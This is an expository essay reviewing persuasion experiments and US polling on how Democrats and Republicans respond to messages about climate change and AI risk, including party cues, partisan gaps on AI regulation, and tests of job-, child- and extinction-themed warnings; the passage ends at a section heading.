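Most climate messages don't try to match their audience's morality, and researchers have now tested enough of them to give some idea of how the parties respond. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) pooled 76 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, which is very small. Support for policies moved less than belief in climate change did. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, concluded from this review that Democrats and Republicans are equally persuadable, but warned that there wasn't enough data to compare audiences very well.

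Willer later helped run a tournament comparing the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change. According to Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, several messages changed attitudes to climate science and policy among both Democrats and Republicans. A plain statement that scientists agree humans are causing climate change increased belief in warming the most, but only by a few percentage points. No message made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organizations.

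The statement about scientific agreement also did well outside the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* had 10,527 participants. The statement corrected their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations and raised their belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but didn't directly raise support for public action. It worked better on people with right-leaning views and people with little trust in climate scientists, because they had more misperceptions to correct. These people should have resisted the statement most if people rejected unwelcome evidence to protect their group's position.

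So the large tests support the modest claim that some messages work better than others, and that a few persuade Republicans whom others don't. The tests give little support to the idea that a message on a divisive subject must match the audience's politics to work, or that such a message usually drives the other side away.

### The case for parallel persuasion

Coppock goes further and argues that opposed groups nearly always respond alike. He draws on 23 survey experiments about subjects such as the minimum wage, gun control, free trade, immigration and drone strikes. He calls the pattern "persuasion in parallel" because, on a graph, the lines for the two groups slope the same way and stay apart.

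Coppock distinguishes two versions of the claim. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which he considers obviously false because a large enough study will always find some difference, such as an effect of 3 percentage points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The weak version is that information doesn't produce backlash, meaning a positive effect in one group and a negative effect in another. None of the experiments in his book found backlash. He says Kahan's theory of cultural cognition is among those that predict it, and that the prediction is wrong.

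Belief in backlash comes largely from a 1979 study by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and concluded that the two groups had moved further apart. But they had asked participants to judge how much their own views had changed, which people are bad at. They had also shown everyone evidence for both sides, so they had no comparison group. Coppock and Andrew Guess repeated the study with 682 people, assigning the evidence at random and measuring opinions directly, and found that supporters and opponents moved in the same direction.

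Coppock attributes the mistake to researchers confusing disliking a message with being unmoved by it. People who oppose gun control will call an argument for it weak and its author biased, but still end up slightly more favourable to gun control than similar people who never read the argument. If he is right, a speaker can infer very little from an audience's angry reaction about whether the argument worked.

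Other studies have also mostly failed to find backfire effects. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested more than fifty corrections of political misinformation and found none that strengthened the false belief. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes a similar pattern when ordinary people, rather than professionals, make the arguments. In the study, people tried to persuade fellow citizens with different political views, and far more attempts succeeded than backfired, even on divisive issues.

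*The Fairest Test* describes one exception, an experiment that gave each person counterarguments tailored to their most deeply held beliefs. Mild counterarguments made people less certain and weakened their attitudes, but vitriolic ones pushed them further towards their original position. This result fits Kahan's account of antagonistic memes better than Coppock's account of persuasion. It also helps explain why Coppock found no backlash, if few of the messages he studied insulted their readers.

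### How unbiased people can disagree about the same study

Even when groups react differently to evidence, bias may not be the reason. Motivated reasoning is reasoning that aims at a conclusion a person wants, and identity-protective cognition is one form of it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments can't isolate motivated reasoning. Democrats and Republicans differ in their beliefs about the world as well as their loyalties, so someone who reasons well from those beliefs can react to evidence in the same way as someone defending their party.

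Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows this. Suppose two people read that a laboratory has found a new technology to be dangerous. Before reading this, Ana thought there was a 90% chance that the technology was dangerous, and Ben thought there was a 10% chance. Neither knows the laboratory, so both give it a 50% chance of being careful. They agree that a careful laboratory gets the right answer 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time.

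For Ana, a careful laboratory would report danger with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

because the technology is probably dangerous and the laboratory would probably notice. A careless laboratory would report danger with probability 0.5. Since she started with even odds between the two, her new estimate that the laboratory is careful is

0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5) = 62%.

Ben does the same calculation from his own starting point. He expects a careful laboratory to report danger with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. His estimate of the probability that this laboratory is careful therefore falls to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5) = 26%.

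They can use the same reasoning to work out how likely the technology is to be dangerous. Averaged over careful and careless laboratories, the probability of a report of danger is 0.7 if the technology is dangerous and 0.3 if it is safe. Applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives the last row of the table.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory is careful, before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Laboratory is careful, after reading | 62% | 26% |
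| Technology is dangerous, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Technology is dangerous, after reading | 95% | 21% |

Ana now thinks well of the laboratory, and Ben thinks it is probably careless. A psychologist who asked them to rate the study would see them praise evidence that agreed with them and dismiss evidence that didn't. Yet both only want to be right, and both have become more worried about the technology. Coppock describes this pattern, in which people reject a message but still move towards it.

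The example applies to the geoengineering experiment, where the main outcome was how much people trusted a study. Differences in prior belief could explain why hierarchical individualists trusted the climate article less than egalitarian communitarians did. But they can't by themselves explain why the gap depended on which news story people had read, since the researchers assigned the stories at random. Readers would also have to differ in their beliefs about scientists who call for emission limits. For example, a hierarchical individualist might think such scientists endorse alarming studies whether or not the studies are sound.

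A Bayesian who distrusts a source enough will hardly change their beliefs in response to it. Coppock imagines climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They think scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it weren't. A new report raises their estimate from 1% to 1.01%. If a reader thought a source was more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was, an alarm would lower their estimate of the danger.

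This flexibility is also a weakness because, as Coppock points out, some set of starting beliefs can account for any reaction, so no persuasion experiment can refute the claim that people are Bayesians. The argument by Tappin and colleagues therefore shows that a split between groups, including the split over Zika, is not enough to prove bias, but not that people are unbiased. The two explanations call for different remedies from a campaigner. Someone who distrusts the messenger may listen to a different one, while someone protecting a group identity needs assurance that agreeing won't look like changing sides.

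### Party against policy

Cues from parties produce the clearest cases of people following their group. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a description of a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. When the description named no party, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When it named a party that supported the programme, students sided with their own party and largely disregarded the content. They still believed they had judged the policy on its merits. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* describes this as "blindness" to the power of group identity.

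Donald Trump has often taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue, and Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) used this to test how Republicans respond to him. They told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans tended to shift toward the position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics. Seth Hill and Gregory Huber (2019) found that people also change their positions when they learn how each party's members of Congress voted.

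NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy, but that encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. This doesn't fit well with Cohen's experiment, in which students had a description of the policy and mostly ignored it. Party cues also don't always polarize people. In *Updating amidst Disagreement*, people who knew their own party's view also took account of the other party's, and learning the other party's view could make them more moderate.

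None of these experiments tested a good argument against an opposing party cue, but Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) did in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some people read an argument along with the news that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position changed people's attitudes, but the argument was about as persuasive with the cue as without it. According to Rand in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them.

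The result held across a wide range of issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly reproduced it in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and it held under several further checks. They were checking the original analysis, so repeating the experiment with new participants would still be useful.

If the effects of cues and arguments simply add up, a message that contains both can look as if it has backfired. In an invented example, an argument for testing AI systems before release raises support by 5 points in each party. News that a Democratic president favours the tests raises support by 8 points among Democrats and lowers it by 8 among Republicans. Together, the two messages raise support by 13 points among Democrats and lower it by 3 among Republicans. Anyone who saw only these totals would conclude that Republicans had reacted against the argument, when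 it had raised their support by 5 points and the president's endorsement had outweighed that gain.

Cues can help in the same way. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* describes an online video campaign with a presenter chosen to appeal to Republicans. Republicans' belief that global warming is happening, is caused by humans and will do harm rose by several percentage points. The videos combined a messenger with arguments, so their separate effects are unknown.

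### Do the two bodies of evidence conflict?

Coppock's and Kahan's findings conflict less than the researchers' rhetoric suggests, partly because they rest on different comparisons. Coppock usually compares people who received a message with people who received none, to see whether the message moved both political groups, while Kahan usually compares two versions of a message to see which leaves those groups further apart. A message could persuade both parties, as Coppock expects, and still persuade one of them less than another version would have.

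Most of the results fit the rule that information moves groups together and group cues move them apart. This rule accounts for the large climate tests, the experiments with Trump and Biden, and the failure to find backfire effects when researchers corrected false claims. It can also account for the divisive Zika stories, which named advocacy groups with obvious politics.

The rule can become circular because many messages contain both information and cues. If researchers decide that a message contained a cue only after seeing it divide people, no result could contradict the rule. They could avoid this by first asking a separate group which party the speaker of each message probably belongs to. If the rule is right, messages that most people can't link to a party should affect both parties similarly. This check would be cheap for examples of AI harm, and researchers could run it before any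 larger experiment.

Parallel persuasion currently has stronger support than the claim that frames routinely divide people, because it rests on many experiments about many issues. The evidence for solution aversion comes from small samples, the geoengineering story reduced polarization only in comparison with a rival story, and moral reframing has had mixed results. But most persuasion experiments use civil messages, and the results on vitriol suggest that hostile ones have different effects. A speaker can probably expect a small gain in both parties from describing an AI harm plainly, but can't count on one when using the harm to mock the other side.

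In *Conversation among critics* (Coppock), the political scientist Diana Mutz asks whether parallel persuasion means that the two sides will never converge. If both move in the same direction by the same amount, the distance between them stays the same. That is discouraging on climate change, where the parties are far apart, but it would be good news on any issue where they still roughly agree.

Coppock thinks the gaps between groups come mainly from cues and from the different information each group encounters. Survey experiments remove the difference in information, but outside them people choose their own news. A story about an AI system's failure might be equally persuasive to Democrats and Republicans but still widen the gap between them if only the channels Democrats watch report it.

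## How partisan is opinion on AI risk already?

How an example affects Democrats and Republicans depends partly on what they already think of AI, and poll results seem to differ on how far apart the parties are. In June 2025 almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans were worried about AI, but in September 2026 Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call its risks very serious.

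Opinion probably moved in between, but pollsters also ask about three different things: how dangerous people think AI is, whether they trust the companies that build it, and whether they want the government to regulate it. A Republican might fear AI, trust OpenAI more than most Democrats do, and still want the government to regulate it. The gap between the parties has clearly opened on trust in companies and probably on perceived risk. There is no good evidence that the gap on regulation is growing, and majorities of both parties want more regulation.

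### How dangerous people think AI is

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The question is so broad that someone tired of customer-service chatbots and someone who fears extinction could give the same answer.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Republicans had been the more concerned party by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. Their share then fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51%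 in 2025. The parties' similar levels of concern in 2025 may therefore be temporary.

Pew repeated the question in June 2026 and found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* breaks the answers down by age and not by party, so it doesn't show how partisan opinion is.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey that described AI as not polarized, also found agreement between the parties. Among its 2,519 respondents, surveyed in October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest of five levels when asked how risky AI will be for society. Respondents had first read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, photo apps and music recommendations as examples, so many of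 them may have had fairly ordinary technology in mind.

A survey from earlier in 2025 found more of a difference between the parties. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April on how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Democrats worried more than Republicans, with independents in between. About half of the respondents also rated several statements from −3 to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger scored 1.2 on average, and agreement with it rose from Republicans to independents to Democrats. So Democrats and Republicans could still differ on a question about severe danger in the same year that Pew found them level.

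Three polls from autumn 2026 found larger gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for the *Economist* about how serious AI's risks are. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group.

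| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| AI is highly risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | October 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 points |

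Since no two rows use the same question, the table can't prove that the parties moved apart. "Very serious" picks out people with strong feelings, and the parties may differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they are worried at all. "Too fast" bears on a current political dispute. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. A Republican who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast is therefore close to disagreeing with the president. Still, the gap between the parties has probably widened, since all three autumn polls lean the same way and continue the movement in Pew's figures from 2021 to 2025.

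Fear of AI catastrophe is too common to be confined to one party. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to think keeping the lead was important. On this evidence, the parties may disagree less about whether the danger exists than about what the country should give up to avoid it.

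The size of the party gap also depends on which harm the pollster names. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worry about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 13-point gap on AI's environmental impact, the smallest party gap for any polluting industry in the poll.

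### Trust in AI companies

The best evidence that the parties are separating is about trust in AI companies, because Pew asked the same question in 2024 and 2026. For the second round, it surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Between the two surveys, that share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The national figure was 59% both times, so it does not show this split.

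The Axios Harris poll of May 2026, which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies, found much the same. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, by contrast, had a gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A partisan gap opened around its competitors but not around Anthropic, which fits the idea that people are responding to each company's politics and not just to AI as a technology. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. That is plausible, but a poll can't separate his influence from other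 changes. For example, young people, who lean towards the Democrats, have become more anxious about entry-level jobs.

Republicans are less distrustful than Democrats, but more than half of them still have little or no confidence in the companies. In a University of Southern California survey, most Republicans also said they don't trust big tech companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Millman (2026) puts the figure for all Americans at 71%.

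Trust in the government to regulate AI has changed even more, and it appears to depend on which party holds the presidency. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said the same. These shifts don't necessarily mean that either party changed its mind about whether AI needs rules.

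### Support for regulation

Two older surveys show why it helps to distinguish support for regulation from perceived risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, and majorities of the officials overall expected more surveillance and more misinformation. The parties differed much more on whether the government should regulate AI. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought it should. In 2023, 84% and 68% did, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16.

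These officials don't fit the solution-aversion account very well. Republican officials disliked regulation more than Democrats did, but they didn't play down the danger correspondingly. This isn't a proper test, because the remedy presented with the danger wasn't randomly assigned, as it was in Campbell and Kay's experiments on climate change. But it does show that a Republican can accept the problem while doubting the usual solution.

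In surveys of the public in 2026, the party gap on AI regulation ranged from zero to 24 points, depending on the question. The figures below come from four of these surveys. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans in October, and Navigator published its results that same month. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

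| Position | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | Tech.co | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| Don't build AI until it is controllable | Tech.co | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
| Guarantee an off switch | Tech.co | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| The government is doing too little to regulate AI | Millman | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
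| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 points |

The partisan gap grows as the question comes closer to judging the current government. Even a Democrat who has never thought about AI has a reason to say that Trump's government is doing too little, and a Republican has a reason not to. A question about an off switch has nothing to do with who is president. AP-NORC found a similar pattern. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. The parties also gave similar answers on protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries.

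The gaps at the top of the table may also be small because those proposals sound sensible and are presented without drawbacks. Someone who supports an off switch in a survey might oppose a particular bill after hearing that it would eliminate jobs or help China, and the Politico poll suggests that Republicans would be more open to the argument about China. Near-unanimous support for control measures is encouraging for people who want to talk about loss of control, but it is support for a goal, and campaigns usually focus on the drawbacks of pursuing it.

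These figures show no clear trend. The partisan gap was 24 points in Annenberg's survey in the spring and 18 points in the University of Southern California's survey in October, which asked nearly the same question. Different samples could easily account for the difference. The October respondents were also answering questions about data centres and trust in big tech, which may have put them in a critical mood. Navigator found that overall support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, but that doesn't measure the partisan gap. All of these surveys came before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so they can't show how the end of the campaign affected opinion.

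### Does either party own the issue?

Voters don't yet seem to think of AI safety as a Democratic cause. If they did, every example of AI harm would start to carry a party cue. *Poll* (Smith, 2026), an NBC News report from March, found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and that voters didn't believe either party was handling AI well. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

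Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same week, reports a significant advantage for Democrats among voters. The two polls may differ because different people answered or because one made it easier to choose "neither". For someone choosing an example, the 39% who have not yet favored either party on the issue matter more than either party's lead.

Opinions on AI regulation divide much more by party when a question names politicians. An Annenberg survey found that majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. But when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. Annenberg stresses that this was the smallest gap among the eight policy areas it asked about, but the others included some of the most partisan subjects in American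 politics. Immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76 points.

The Harris question asked people to compare two politicians, so it doesn't measure how much a cue changes support for a policy. To measure that, researchers would have to describe the same AI rule to everyone and randomly vary which party they say backs it, which none of the surveys above did. There is some reason to expect a sizeable effect, because Trump influenced less informed Republicans in Barber and Pope's experiment and most voters know little about AI policy.

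### A politician without a party

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why parties had given AI so little attention, and tested whether politicians would gain from talking about it. They ran an experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Participants read either no statement or one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

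Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and gave arguments for their view. They could also choose one of three real Change.org petitions to sign, or none. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered these figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
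|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant effect |

The researchers conclude that politicizing AI changes what people want but makes them less willing to act, which would explain why politicians have left the issue alone. The results support a narrower claim, because only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a person warning about AI would say, raised demand for intervention the most and had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses is less impressive than it looks, since people had just read about job losses and passed a comprehension test on them.

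The statements didn't push people towards extremes either. The people who responded to the optimistic statement were those who started out pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Coppock would predict this pattern. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements also made the balanced petition more popular.

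The effects didn't differ significantly between left and right. But each version of the experiment had roughly 3,000 participants, so a difference of four or five points could have gone unnoticed. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later.

This study uses "politicizing" in an unusual sense, because the politician was invented and had no party. The researchers use "polarization" to mean choosing the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one, not a gap between Democrats and Republicans. All three statements were also about work. The experiment gives some reassurance that a politician whose party is unknown to the audience can warn about AI without alienating half of them.

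That condition is getting harder to meet. When the researchers ran the experiment, neither American party had made AI a prominent part of its platform. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, and by then data centres had become an issue in major midterm races. Repeating the experiment with the same pessimistic statement, attributed at random to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody, would show how much of its effect remains when it is attributed to a party's politician.

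## Do jobs and children persuade more people than extinction does?

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI, recommends talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. Its main evidence is a test in which Americans liked messages on those two themes best and messages about existential risk least. But the test didn't measure whether any message changed anyone's mind. Experiments that did measure change suggest that warnings about extinction can raise concern a little, and that warnings about job loss don't always work.

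### Eighteen messages in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that most people want AI regulated, but politicians can safely ignore this because few people rank AI among the most important issues. Three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. The researchers think campaigners would do better to talk about harms that people can picture in their own lives.

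To test this, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

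| Theme | Overall result | Notable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | Very strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second | Very strong among people aged 65 and over; stronger among women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Often picked as least compelling | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Often picked as least compelling | Stronger among people aged 25 to 34 |
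| Existential risk | Last | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can greatly lower a theme's average, and this may have happened to existential risk too. The result for children is more reliable because all three messages about them did similarly well.

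Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they call existential risk the "lowest-performing theme across all demographics". The theme ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but not among the youngest adults. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore score highest in a test without giving people a reason to contact a politician.

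### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff, the method behind this test, is good at separating messages that people would otherwise rate alike. If people score messages one at a time, they tend to give many of them high marks. MaxDiff makes them choose. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown.

If a message appears 1,000 times and respondents pick it as best 200 times and as worst 350 times, it scores −0.15. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero, however persuasive they are. A negative score therefore means only that a message did worse than the messages it was compared with.

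Even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people. In the invented example below, researchers show people one message or none, then ask whether the government should require safety tests for AI.

| Message (invented data) | Support in country A | Support in country B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Jobs | 60% | 52% |
| Children | 58% | 51% |
| Extinction | 55% | 44% |

The Seismic test can't show whether the extinction message raises or lowers support, because it had no group that saw no messages. Imagine two countries where people prefer the messages that persuade them most, and where the jobs message persuades most and the extinction message least. In country A, the extinction message raises support by five points, about as much as Coppock's typical op-ed or video. In country B, it lowers support by six points. A MaxDiff test would give the same order in both countries, with jobs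 first and extinction last.

The result for Trump voters has the same limitation. Relative to the other messages, they liked the ones about weapons more than other voters did. That makes weapons a promising theme to test on Republicans, but it doesn't show that those messages raise Republican support for regulation.

### Liking an argument without being moved by it

People's preferences may not match what persuades them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four small surveys with about 570 Americans in total. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read an argument for AI risk, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

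One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the decoy was the third most compelling argument but the third worst at raising people's estimates. Some respondents may have meant only that AI probably will make a lot of music. Either way, "compelling" ratings were a poor guide to which arguments increased concern about extinction, and MaxDiff tests rely on the same word.

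In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%. The best arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing catastrophic tools or change happening too fast. Arguments that presented AI systems as dangerous new agents did less well.

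The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it gave 5% as an example of experts' risk estimates. Many respondents had started with a higher estimate, so the figure may have reassured them. A speaker who quotes a similar figure to an already worried audience could reassure them too.

In the first survey, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. AI Impacts ran these quick polls mainly out of curiosity, and the way people entered their answers also affected the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the reversal suggests that tests without counterarguments may overstate how persuasive an argument is.

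### Headlines about extinction

Much larger experiments have tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some people read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, while others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

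The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. The last column corrects for multiple comparisons, since the researchers tested 69 hypotheses.

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
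| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would have a big impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
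| Immediate harms would have a big impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If extinction crowded out other worries, the changes for immediate harms would be negative. Only one was, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the headlines could still affect what funders and regulators pay attention to, which a survey of individuals can't measure.

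The experiments also show that an argument can rank low and still have an effect. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, which fits the order in the Seismic test. But headlines about existential risk still made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 6 or 7% of the length of the five-point scale. The change is modest, and we can't infer from it how many people would support a law. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but don't report separate effects for the left and right in their main article.

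### Warnings about everyday harms

Arguments about everyday harms have had some success at persuading people in controlled experiments. In a May 2024 survey of 3,165 American adults, some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a matching article on AI's benefits in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI.

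On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 and had no detectable effect on support for regulation. So people responded more strongly to the article on risks, but it reduced their support for development more than it increased their support for regulation.

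The experiment combined several harms, so it can't show how much of the effect came from jobs. The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and controls had no article to read. The people who remained in the other two groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the controls. The researchers left differences between demographic groups to future work.

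Warnings about job loss alone have had mixed results. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement about work raised demand for political intervention. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 test in which some Americans read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. The 2026 version did not cause much more worry, which suggests that closeness is not what makes a threat persuasive. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

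Short warnings about extinction can also be weak. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, one group read a single sentence that included the possibility that AI would end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% in that group and 58% among people who didn't read the sentence. The experiment also tested pictures of menacing robots from films, and they made no difference. A single sentence differs too much from a 400-word article for these results to show that everyday harms persuade better.

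### An evening at Harvard

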